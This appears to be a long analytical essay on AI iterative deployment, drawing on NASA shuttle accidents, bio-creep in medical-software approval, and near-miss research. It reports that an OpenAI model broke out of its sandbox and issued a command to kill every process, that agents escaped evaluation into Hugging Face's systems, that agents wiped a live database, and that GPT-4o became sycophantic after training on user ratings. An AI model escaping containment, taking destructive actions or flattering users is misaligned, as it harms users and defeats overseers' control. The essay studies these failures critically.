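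OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, because it had found that its models became worse at this. It built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can halt the work until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

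NASA kept flying after the foam strike of October 2002 without waiting for its study of the cause, whereas OpenAI stopped and investigated before it resumed. OpenAI also didn't need thousands of cases before acting, because a model breaking out of its sandbox is alarming even the first time.

It is less clear that the repair worked. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions have run since the restart, and even 1,000 without a serious failure would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. The model also doesn't behave the same way each time, so a replay can't fully reproduce the original incident. One of the supposedly minor failures was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. Perhaps OpenAI considered this minor because it put only one workspace at risk, but the command would have done harm if it hadn't timed out.

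OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but participants outside the company had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries credit it.

### Faults that were hard to see

Anthropic's experience with its Claude models in 2025 is less encouraging. The company changed its systems often, tried changes on canary groups first and had millions of users. It still took about a month to find and start fixing the first of three faults, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The faults were in the computer systems that run Claude, and they overlapped:

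| Fault | Began | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers meant for much longer texts, which gave worse answers | Fix began on 4 September and reached the last platform on 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
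| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The system sometimes discarded the most likely next word | Rollback on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

The routing error at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic between servers, and the share climbed to 16 percent in the worst hour two days later. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none, and their complaints seemed to contradict each other.

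Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users hadn't reported them. In early August the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and when they surged on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

Small changes helped less than they should have because several were in use at once and engineers had no clear way to match complaints to any one of them. The compiler bug had also been hidden by a workaround that Anthropic added for a related problem in December 2024. Anthropic removed the workaround the following August because it believed it had fixed the cause of that problem.

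A made-up example shows why having so many users didn't help. Suppose five percent of Claude's answers were normally bad, and the routing error raised this to 25 percent for the requests it affected. If only 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted, the overall rate would rise from 5 percent to 5.16 percent. To detect that difference, Anthropic would need about 300,000 accurately graded answers from before the change and as many from after it. If it compared the faulty servers directly with the others, it would need about 50 from each group. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. These could make that kind of comparison possible if Anthropic keeps the results for different servers separate.

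## The pessimistic view that frequent releases relax standards faster

Every release gives a company a chance to find a fault or to accept one. At NASA, people grew more tolerant of anomalies each time they accepted one and the crew came home. If standards loosen with each acceptance rather than with each year, a company that releases more often will loosen its standards sooner. NASA took almost five years to fly the 24 missions before Challenger's last. A company that updates its model every month makes 24 updates in two years, and one that updates every week makes that many in under six months.

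NASA relaxed its standards after accepting damage far fewer than 24 times. Only about seven of the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident damaged a field joint, the kind that failed in the accident, although damage to the nozzle joints was more common.

This comparison is too harsh because it counts every update as an acceptance. Many updates contain no anomaly to excuse, and it isn't clear how much each acceptance loosens a standard. The six-month figure measures only how quickly opportunities to accept an anomaly arise. But a weekly update probably gets much less discussion than a shuttle flight did, so staff may accept a fault without realizing they have made a decision.

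### How small declines add up

A model can also get steadily worse under a rule that nobody relaxes. Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer in 2 percent of conversations, and the company approves an update if it is at most 0.5 percentage points worse than the version it replaces. This sounds reasonable, since the update may bring other benefits. But if every update uses the whole allowance, the fault rate after n updates is:

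fault rate = 2% + n × 0.5%

After 12 updates the rate is 8 percent, four times the starting rate. That takes a year with monthly updates and 12 weeks with weekly ones. The company used a moving baseline, judging each version against its predecessor. With a fixed baseline, it would compare every update with the original version, and the same allowance would cap the rate at 2.5 percent.

Having millions of users helps less here than one might expect. The company needs about 14,000 cases per version to detect a rise from 2 to 2.5 percent, by the formula for A/B tests, but the rule allows that rise, so detecting it changes nothing. Detecting the full rise from 2 to 8 percent takes only about 210 cases per version, but someone has to think of testing the original again. An AI company can easily do this if it has kept a copy. NASA also had a fixed baseline, since the original joint design allowed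 no erosion, but its engineers gradually stopped using it.

Medical statisticians call this kind of decline "bio-creep". They first worried about it in drug trials where a company only has to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, a series of successful trials can end with a much worse drug.

The US Food and Drug Administration traditionally approved medical software only in a "locked" form, with a separate review for each later change. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update software that learns from data, under a procedure agreed in advance. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) used simulations to test whether such procedures would allow bio-creep. They considered the danger greater than with drugs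 because software is quicker and easier to change.

Their imaginary manufacturer kept proposing new versions of a diagnostic test. The researchers measured its sensitivity (the share of sick people it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An acceptable version had to be better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

In a simulation designed to cause creep, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the manufacturer alternated which measure got worse. The manufacturer could point to a real improvement in every version, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower. With a moving baseline, the manufacturer got about nine updates approved, and sensitivity fell from 78.8 to 71.5 percent, so the test would miss 285 out of 1,000 sick patients instead of 212.

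Chatbot updates often involve similar trade-offs. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well with users in A/B tests but made the chatbot more flattering, while the GPT-6 Luna update of October 2026 reduced flattery but increased factual errors. A company that can always point to an improvement may be slow to notice a decline.

### Approval rules that control the creep

Feng and colleagues compared six policies. The table gives the test's sensitivity in three of their simulations. The first two result columns are for the version in use at the end, and the last is the average over the whole run.

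| Policy | What the manufacturer must compare a new version with | Declining versions | Versions that improve and decline in turn | Improving versions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Nothing | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Moving baseline ("Reset") | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
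| Fixed baseline ("Baseline") | The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | Every approved version, with a reward for clear improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

A fixed baseline controlled the creep when versions only declined. It worked poorly when they first improved and then declined, because the manufacturer could give up most of the improvement and still do no worse than the original. In the chatbot example, if several updates had reduced the fault rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, a fixed baseline would still let it rise to 2.5 percent.

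The BAC and BABR policies controlled the creep in both cases. They require the manufacturer to show that a new version is acceptable compared with every version approved so far, so the standard rises whenever the product improves. The improved chatbot could then get no worse than 1.5 percent.

Both policies also limit mistaken approvals. If a test passes 5 percent of bad updates and a manufacturer submits 24 of them, there is a 71 percent chance that at least one gets through. Under BAC, the manufacturer has a fixed allowance for mistaken approvals. Each new test uses part of the allowance, and the manufacturer gets that part back after a set period. In the simulations, the allowance was an average of 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds. Under BABR, the manufacturer also gets more allowance when it proves that a version is clearly better.

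One objection is that most updates are meant to be improvements. When the simulated manufacturer kept training its model on more data, approving every update gave the best results, and never updating gave by far the worst. BAC and BABR ended within one point of the best result but took longer to get there. So someone worried about creep can't simply recommend fewer updates.

Even the moving baseline did slightly better than BAC and BABR when versions alternately improved and declined. Both performance measures apparently moved together in that simulation, so a version that got worse on one had no improvement on the other to justify it. A moving baseline seems dangerous mainly when each update makes some things better and others worse.

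Feng and colleagues built the declining simulation to produce creep, so it shows that creep can happen but not how often it does. Still, a manufacturer could cause creep without intending any harm, by seeking a simpler or cheaper product or by repeatedly fitting its model too closely to the training data.

BAC and BABR work only while conditions stay fairly stable. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing, sensitivity under BAC ended at 63 percent, compared with 77 percent for the original version. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that such protection against bio-creep depends on the data distribution staying the same. That condition is hard to meet for chatbots, because people keep finding new uses for them.

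Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. A model that changes every week would go through about a hundred updates between reviews.

### Why people may stop objecting

The simulated manufacturer never changes its five-point margin, but real managers can also widen theirs. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to this whatever their staff intend. They drew four mechanisms from earlier research on accidents:

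- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle to the schedule. For AI developers, the pressure comes from commercial rivals and from the contest between the United States and China.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat a lack of disasters as evidence of safety. Each generation that a company releases without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
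- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who make decisions. Safety researchers and product managers may work in separate teams, with different incentives and different information.
- Erosion of independent oversight occurs when regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate. AI companies largely write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide what the results mean.

Barkett and colleagues illustrate these mechanisms with Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. They think AI companies may be in a worse position than NASA or Boeing, because all four mechanisms operate at once in young organizations with no mature standards to follow. They also warn that a company can complete every safety process and still drift, because the drift happens within those processes. NASA, for example, followed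 a formal procedure for each of its waivers.

All three cases that Barkett and colleagues discuss ended in disaster. They acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. An organization that faced the same pressures and corrected itself would be unlikely to attract a public inquiry.

Their most recent evidence is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment where OpenAI was evaluating them and got into Hugging Face's systems. This was a serious failure, but it happened during testing, so it is better evidence about OpenAI's containment than about how often OpenAI releases products.

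### Who has to prove what

The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold. NASA had originally required proof that a launch was safe, but Barkett and colleagues think that by then anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

A staged rollout can work the same way if the company moves to the next stage unless it sees evidence of harm. Barkett and colleagues want the rollout to advance only with affirmative evidence of safety, and they want the authority to halt a release to be independent of the authority to ship it. They also want each new generation to have its own evidence, with earlier successful releases serving as "precedent rather than proof".

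How often a company releases a worse update depends heavily on its rule for releasing. Suppose an update doubles the rate of some fault from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, and the company tests each version on only 600 cases, a quarter of what it needs to detect the doubling reliably. If it releases updates unless the test clearly shows harm, it will release this one about 70 percent of the time. Requiring the test to show that the update is less than half a percentage point worse would almost always prevent its release, but with so few cases, the company would also hold back roughly 85 percent of harmless updates.

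The company can solve this problem for common faults by collecting more cases. It needs about 6,300 cases per version to clear a harmless update 80 percent of the time. Collecting them takes about 15 minutes at the rate assumed earlier for ChatGPT's A/B tests.

When a fault is rare, updating often conflicts with gathering enough evidence from use. If a fault occurs once in a million cases and the company will tolerate a rise of at most 50%, it needs 64 million cases per version, which take about three months to collect. A company that updates its model every few weeks would replace the version before it had the evidence to approve it. It could still rely on other evidence, such as difficult test cases written to provoke the fault, but it couldn't claim to have shown through use that the update was safe.

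OpenAI's recent requirement for safety cases moves towards what Barkett and colleagues want, but it doesn't by itself make the person who can halt a release independent of the person who wants to ship it.

Barkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI companies are normalizing deviance, admitting that "consistency is not proof". Departures of safety staff and revisions to safety policies fit their account, but would also fit if companies were learning under difficult conditions. They write that the full evidence for normalization exists only after the disaster the theory predicts. AI companies are also much more aware of these risks than NASA was, and Barkett and colleagues call the claim that awareness is not enough "easier to assert than to verify".

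They propose a partial test. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about risks. If companies are normalizing deviance, the changes should follow events such as a competitor's launch. The two explanations may be hard to separate in practice, because a company can learn about a risk and lose ground to a rival in the same month.

### Growing trust in unreliable agents

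People who use AI can also lower their standards, and may do so much faster than the developers. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued this in December 2025 in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on his blog Embrace The Red. He was concerned with agents, AI systems that take actions such as running commands or sending messages.

Rehberger argues that a language model's output is inherently untrustworthy and that other software should check it before anything important happens. The model may misunderstand its instructions or lose track of the context. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or document that the model reads (prompt injection). But most of the time nothing goes wrong, and organizations gradually relax their controls or stop having a person check the output because "it worked last time".

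Rehberger thinks standards relax through a series of "temporary" shortcuts that become the new baseline, until people forget why they had the safeguards. Agents have already mistakenly formatted hard drives and wiped a company's live database. He also points out that vendors promote their agents while warning that the same agents could compromise a customer's computer.

An agent can build a long record of success with its user quickly. If a programmer approves 50 of its commands a day, she will have seen 24 safe ones before the first day is over, the same as the number of safe Shuttle flights NASA had before the Challenger accident.

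The record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If faults occur at random, 24 safe commands make a very high fault rate unlikely, but we can learn almost nothing from them about an attacker who hasn't tried yet. Rehberger writes that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison (2025), in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, had been worrying about the same thing and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm.

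Trusting an agent more can be reasonable, since newer agents may be more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to extend their trust as a system proves reliable on less important work. An organization that measures its agent's errors and tests it against attacks has a reason to relax some controls. Rehberger's criticism applies to organizations that relax controls only because nothing bad has happened so far.

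### The dispute over iterative deployment in October 2026

The most direct attack on iterative deployment came from David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He explained his resignation in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

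Robinson described iterative deployment as trial and error that "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that these failures were growing in scale as systems became more capable. Mint quotes him as saying that the company's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He concluded that "the time for trial and error is over", The Indian Express reports.

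He asked AI companies to make more use of safety expertise from other fields, and researchers to develop new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Robinson says AI companies need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

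Frequent releases don't necessarily produce more failures. If a company splits one large change into ten small ones, and each is a tenth as likely to cause a failure, the expected number of failures stays the same. Robinson's point about scale is harder to answer, because splitting up a change doesn't limit the damage a very capable system can do when it fails.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to Mint, it also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra supports OpenAI's claim that it holds models back. But OpenAI paused its long-running model earlier in the year after the model had misbehaved, which is still trial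 and error.

Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, was more receptive. He called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Mowshowitz thought Robinson's remedies didn't go far enough, because they would have suited the systems of six months earlier.

Miles Brundage, who had defended GPT-2's gradual release as an early case of iterative deployment, now said he regretted helping to spread the idea. He wrote that it might have made sense briefly in the days of GPT-3, but not after "many deaths have been tied to AI" and with far greater dangers approaching. He still thought companies should learn from experience when there is no other way, but he objected to releasing products with "already-known flaws", which speeds up shipping but not learning.

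An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him not to regret it. He wrote that iterative deployment had been "a massive success", and that if companies had now learned that it was too dangerous to scale much further, they had learned it through iterative deployment. This is a fair defence of having used the method, provided that the lessons were worth the harm done in learning them, but it is not a reason to continue, because someone who accepts the lesson should change the method.

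Brundage answered that people meant very different things by the term. He said he had no regrets if it just meant getting some real-world experience, but that he should have realized it would end up "giving license to sloppiness".

Brundage and roon may therefore disagree less about the principle than about how companies have applied it. When OpenAI released the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, its tests had given conflicting results on self-harm, so it could still learn something from how people used the model. The GPT-6 Luna update is closer to what Brundage complained about, unless OpenAI expected to learn something new from users about factual errors it had already measured.

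## Do frequent small failures teach organizations or reassure them?

A company that releases a flawed product may learn from the flaw or get used to it. Studies of rocket launches, hospitals, airlines and drug companies give some support to both possibilities. Organizations probably learn from events they recognize as failures. But people tend to see a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) as a success, and then take more risk.

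### Two early theories

Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argued in *Challenger* that NASA's successes helped cause the accident, through a process they called fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have different responsibilities and partly conflicting goals. An engineer might add a safety margin, and after enough safe flights a manager might regard it as waste. Each success makes people more confident about the next attempt, so they trim safety margins a little more. This makes failure more likely, and it continues until something serious goes wrong.

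If Starbuck and Milliken are right, small failures help only when they lead an organization to stop trimming its safety margins, and the scorched O-rings did not lead NASA to stop. But their argument is based on a single disaster, the loss of Challenger.

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations can learn from rare events. An organization can study each event in more depth, as the Columbia investigators did, or imagine events that nearly happened. Neither guarantees a correct conclusion. People also have to agree on what an event meant before they can act on it together, and they may agree on the wrong interpretation. For example, NASA's reviewers agreed for years that eroded O-rings were an acceptable risk.

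An AI company has plenty of its models' clumsy answers to learn from, but like NASA, it has only one case or none of the most severe harms.

### Lessons from rocket launches

Rocket launches are useful for studying failure because failed launches are hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) analysed more than 4,600 launches by organizations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Of these, 426 (about nine percent) failed. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how an organization's past successes and failures affected its later launches.

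*Making the Most of Failure*, published in strategy+business, reports that organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record. Madsen and Desai found little sign of learning from success. After a year, organizations kept 34 percent of what they did learn from success, compared with 89 percent of what they learned from failure. At those rates, half the knowledge from a success would be gone in about eight months, and half the knowledge from a failure in about six years. "Knowledge" here means the effect of past launches on later results, since nobody tested what the staff remembered.

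This is only partly good news for iterative deployment, because a failed launch is expensive and public, and the same research suggests that organizations learn poorly from near misses and small failures. Desai gave an example in *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010). Foam hit one of Atlantis's boosters in October 2002, but NASA counted the flight as a success and did little to follow up. After foam destroyed Columbia a few months later, a major investigation recommended 29 changes.

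### A problem with the usual method

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on studies of this kind, including Madsen and Desai's. Such studies usually predict the next result from separate running totals of past successes and failures, a method that can produce apparent evidence of learning when none has occurred.

Running totals of successes and failures can make an organization appear to learn from failure even when its launches fail purely by chance. The total of successes climbs until a launch fails, so a high total seems to make failure more likely. The total of failures then rises by one and the successes resume, so the failure seems to have made the organization safer. Running totals also violate an assumption behind ordinary significance tests. In simulated data with no learning, results were statistically significant about half the time, when they should have been significant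 only 5 percent of the time.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* then examines American liver transplants, where about 1 percent of patients died within a day. When measured by the usual method, hospitals seemed to learn from these deaths, but they seemed to learn twice as much when a computer assigned the deaths to patients at random.

A more reliable method is to check whether a recent failure affects the next few cases. Among more than 111,000 transplants from 1989 to 2011, a death within a day did not make the hospital's next patient safer. That patient's risk of dying within a day was about 1.9 percent, compared with the usual 1.2 percent, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1 and 2.5 percent. Earlier deaths among the hospital's last ten transplants made no clear difference.

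Hospitals may still have learned something. A temporary problem, such as a shortage of experienced staff, could cause two deaths in a row and hide any improvement. Hospitals averaged about nine days between transplants, so ten transplants took roughly three months. This method would miss lessons that took longer than that to put into practice, as NASA's did after each accident. Madsen and Desai's model may also avoid part of the problem, since its details differ. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

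### How a near miss comes to look like a success

Experiments avoid the problem with running totals because the researchers decide what each participant is told. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly higher than after a failure.

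In further experiments, participants who had read about earlier near misses were more likely to choose the riskier of two options. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager could therefore quote the same risk figure and still act as if the danger had shrunk. However, the participants were individuals making hypothetical choices, and a real organization has reviews that might correct such decisions.

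People can reasonably take some comfort when a disaster doesn't happen, since a dangerous system would have more of them. But the near miss itself may be a sign of danger. Suppose a manager thinks a design is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. The percentages in the middle columns are invented, and the last column follows from them by Bayes' rule.

| Result of one flight | If the design is dangerous | If it is fairly safe | Chance that it is dangerous, given this result |
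|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 10% | 1% | 91% |
| Near miss | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Nothing unusual | 40% | 89% | 31% |

After a near miss, the manager should be much more worried than before. If she records it as an ordinary success, she will think there is a 31 percent chance that the design is dangerous when she should think 83 percent. The gap is large because, in this example, near misses are five times as common with the dangerous design. If they were equally common with both designs, she would learn nothing from a near miss about which design she had.

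Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied near misses, events that ended well only by chance, in settings that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who think of such an event as a disaster that didn't happen feel resilient and take fewer precautions, while people who think of it as a disaster that almost happened feel vulnerable and take more. According to a summary on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk, visible harm encourages the more cautious reaction, as when a storm spares someone's house but flattens the one next door.

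Keith, Horvath and Klamar (2020), in *The more severe the merrier*, similarly found that people learned more from errors with severe consequences. This complicates the optimistic view, which relies on catching problems while they are small. Although small failures do less damage, people may learn less from each one.

### Which near misses airlines learned from

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) covers 64 commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after accidents, both their own and other airlines'. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, they learned from near misses only when the near miss fit a recognized category and people knew that this category had caused accidents before.

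Near misses are often hard to interpret even with good data. Madsen and colleagues cite a month of ground-tracking records for vehicles and aircraft at four airports. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had the most cases, 21, but it also had the most traffic. Atlanta had about 8 such cases for every 100,000 times that aircraft came near each other, while Memphis had about 30. Madsen and colleagues asked whether Atlanta's cases were a sign of danger or of skill at handling aircraft close together, which can't be determined from a count of near misses.

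Recognized categories may help because they make clear that somebody has to act. NASA's managers declined to classify the foam strike on Atlantis as an In-Flight Anomaly, so nobody had to explain its cause before the next launch. But the airline study doesn't prove that categories cause learning, because airlines may pay more attention to near misses involving hazards that have already killed people.

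People also have to report a near miss before anyone can learn from it. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Madsen's research on two decades of anomalies in NASA's unmanned flights. Staff were more likely to report near misses when the organization put safety ahead of other goals or stressed the project's importance. A fall in reports may therefore mean that people have stopped paying attention.

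### How quickly the lesson fades

Even a serious failure may change an organization only for a while. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler developed this idea from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). Of the 146 companies they studied, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. An error could be a drug withdrawn for safety reasons, a new drug the US regulator refused to approve, or a new boxed warning on a label.

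*On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT Austin News, 2016) reports that after an error, drug companies applied for fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles on new clinical trials. The researchers took this as a shift from innovation to safety. The shift then weakened, and companies returned to other priorities that led to new errors. Polidoro, one of the researchers, said that "no single data point in our entire sample" showed a company equally good at innovation and safety.

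Patents and articles are rough measures, because a company might publish more trials to rescue a drug's reputation without becoming more careful. Eight years is also a short time to observe a cycle of learning and forgetting. Still, the pattern resembles what happened to NASA's reforms after Challenger. In a 2016 opinion piece for UT Austin News, *On Challenger Anniversary, We Need to do Better Remembering Lessons*, Polidoro blamed such forgetting partly on regulators and journalists moving on to the next crisis, and partly on changes inside the organization, where experienced people leave and a quiet period creates a false sense of security.

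Organizations forget failures partly because staff leave and press attention fades. Both depend mostly on how much time has passed, so a company that releases often would make more decisions while it still remembered the last failure. A false sense of security also causes forgetting, but it may depend more on how many releases go well. If that is the main cause, a company that releases weekly could forget about as much in a month as NASA did in a year.

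### Whether a faster pace helps

*Take Your Time?* (Desai and Madsen, 2022) tested the effect of pace more directly, using the history of orbital launches from 1957 to 2017. Organizations generally learned more when they launched in quicker succession, but a slower pace was better for new or complex activities and after a recent failure.

*Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* gives one reason why speed might help. In its computer simulations, learning became harder as the delay between an action and its result grew, and organizations gave up on promising strategies because the benefits took too long to appear. A NASA crew faced this kind of delay in June 1985, when it launched before Thiokol had taken apart the booster from April.

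Frequent failures can also divide an organization's attention. *Driven to Distraction* argues that failures blamed on human error leave people with less attention for other lessons. An AI company that spent a week finding out who had approved a bad update might have little time to ask why its tests had missed the fault.

Desai and Madsen's results suggest that an AI company should move quickly with routine changes to a familiar model and slow down when a model can do something new or has just misbehaved. OpenAI slowed down in this way when it paused its long-running model after the sandbox escape. But their evidence comes from the same industry as Madsen and Desai's earlier study, so it does not confirm that study fully independently. A launch also gives a clear result within minutes or hours, whereas OpenAI took days to decide that its flattering GPT-4o update had gone wrong.

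### How far the findings apply to AI developers

The launch studies apply best to failures that nobody can dispute, such as a model breaking out of its sandbox. Most updates are harder to classify. The GPT-4o update counted as a success in OpenAI's A/B test but as a failure a few days after release. A company can leave less room for dispute by writing down before a release what result would count as a failure.

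The results of the near-miss experiments probably apply more widely. NASA's staff and contractors made the same mistake as students, and there is no obvious reason to expect better from people who release software. AI companies have more numerical tests, but these help only if managers have to act on the results. Otherwise a manager can accept the measured risk and still feel safe because the last release went well.

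Chatbot faults are also often too mild to alarm anyone. A wrong answer may harm one person, who never meets the thousands of others with the same problem. The people deciding on a release may see only a small change in a percentage. If they also read the worst conversations, they might react more as people do to a near-disaster.

The airline findings suggest that unfamiliar faults are the most likely to be missed. OpenAI promised or added new tests after both the GPT-4o update and its long-running model's escapes. That is a sign of learning, but the next unfamiliar fault may again have no category and nobody responsible for it. Having a category isn't enough either, since OpenAI released the GPT-6 Luna update despite the factual errors it had measured.

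Airlines and drug companies also have regulators who define many of their errors. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what counts as a failure, so they may learn less from their mistakes than these studies suggest.

### How to test this on AI releases

To study this directly, researchers would record, for each release decision, the faults the company knew about, how serious it thought they were, who had to act on them, and whether it fixed them, accepted them or held the update back. They would then check whether a recent fault made the next few decisions stricter or looser, without using running totals. Even a company that releases monthly makes too few decisions for this test, so the study would need several companies. If some released weekly and others every few months, it could also show whether forgetting depends on elapsed time or on the number of releases without faults.

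Stricter decisions wouldn't necessarily mean a company had learned, because its newer models might have worse faults. Researchers could control for this by slipping old cases into current reviews, with the dates and outcomes removed. If reviewers now accepted a fault the company had rejected a year earlier, its standards would have loosened. That could still be justified if the company had since found good evidence that the fault was harmless, so the reviewers would have to give their reasons.

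An experiment like Dillon and Tinsley's would be quicker. Release managers would all judge the same imaginary update, but the researchers would randomly give them one of four histories:

- no earlier fault
- a similar fault that harmed nobody
- a similar fault that almost caused serious harm
- a similar fault that did cause serious harm

Managers who read about the harmless fault should hold the update back more often than those who read about no fault if small failures teach, and less often if small failures reassure. If 60 percent of managers normally held the update back, and reading about a harmless earlier fault reduced this to 40 percent, the experiment would need about 100 people per group, or 400 in all, according to the formula for A/B tests. That is probably more release managers than any one AI company has, but several companies could take part.

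## Does user feedback correct a model's drift or cause it?

User feedback can correct a model's drift or cause it, depending on how the company uses the feedback. Complaints can alert staff to drift if they investigate them. But if the company trains its model to earn better ratings, the model may learn to please people in ways that are bad for them.

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, which probably helped make the model flatter people. Users' complaints then helped the company notice the flattery. The change was a kind of behavioural drift (a gradual shift in a deployed model's behaviour that nobody chose), although much of it came in a single update.

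### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so OpenAI had reason to expect an improvement, but people may give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check".

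OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures, but a made-up example shows how it could happen. Suppose someone asks a model about a bad business plan. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 80 points and a flattering one 50, while users' ratings would give the candid answer 50 and the flattering one 90. The company then gives users' ratings 30 percent of the total weight and makes another change that accidentally raises the main signal's score for the flattering answer from 50 to 65.

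| Version of the training | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 80 | 50 |
| With users' ratings only | 71 | 62 |
| With the accidental adjustment only | 80 | 65 |
| With both | 71 | 72.5 |

The candid answer still wins after either change alone, so separate tests would find nothing wrong. With both changes, training favours flattery.

### Five days in April

The finished update did more than pay compliments. OpenAI found that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company withdrew it within a week:

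| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, then changed the system prompt late on Sunday |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published a short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Published a longer one |

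OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not specifically asked its expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Some of its researchers were also studying related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI released the model despite its experts' doubts because users in the A/B test had responded well. But one measure in that test was the share of thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A good result was therefore partly a sign that the training had worked, and it couldn't show whether the model deserved the approval.

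OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Why both sides can claim the case

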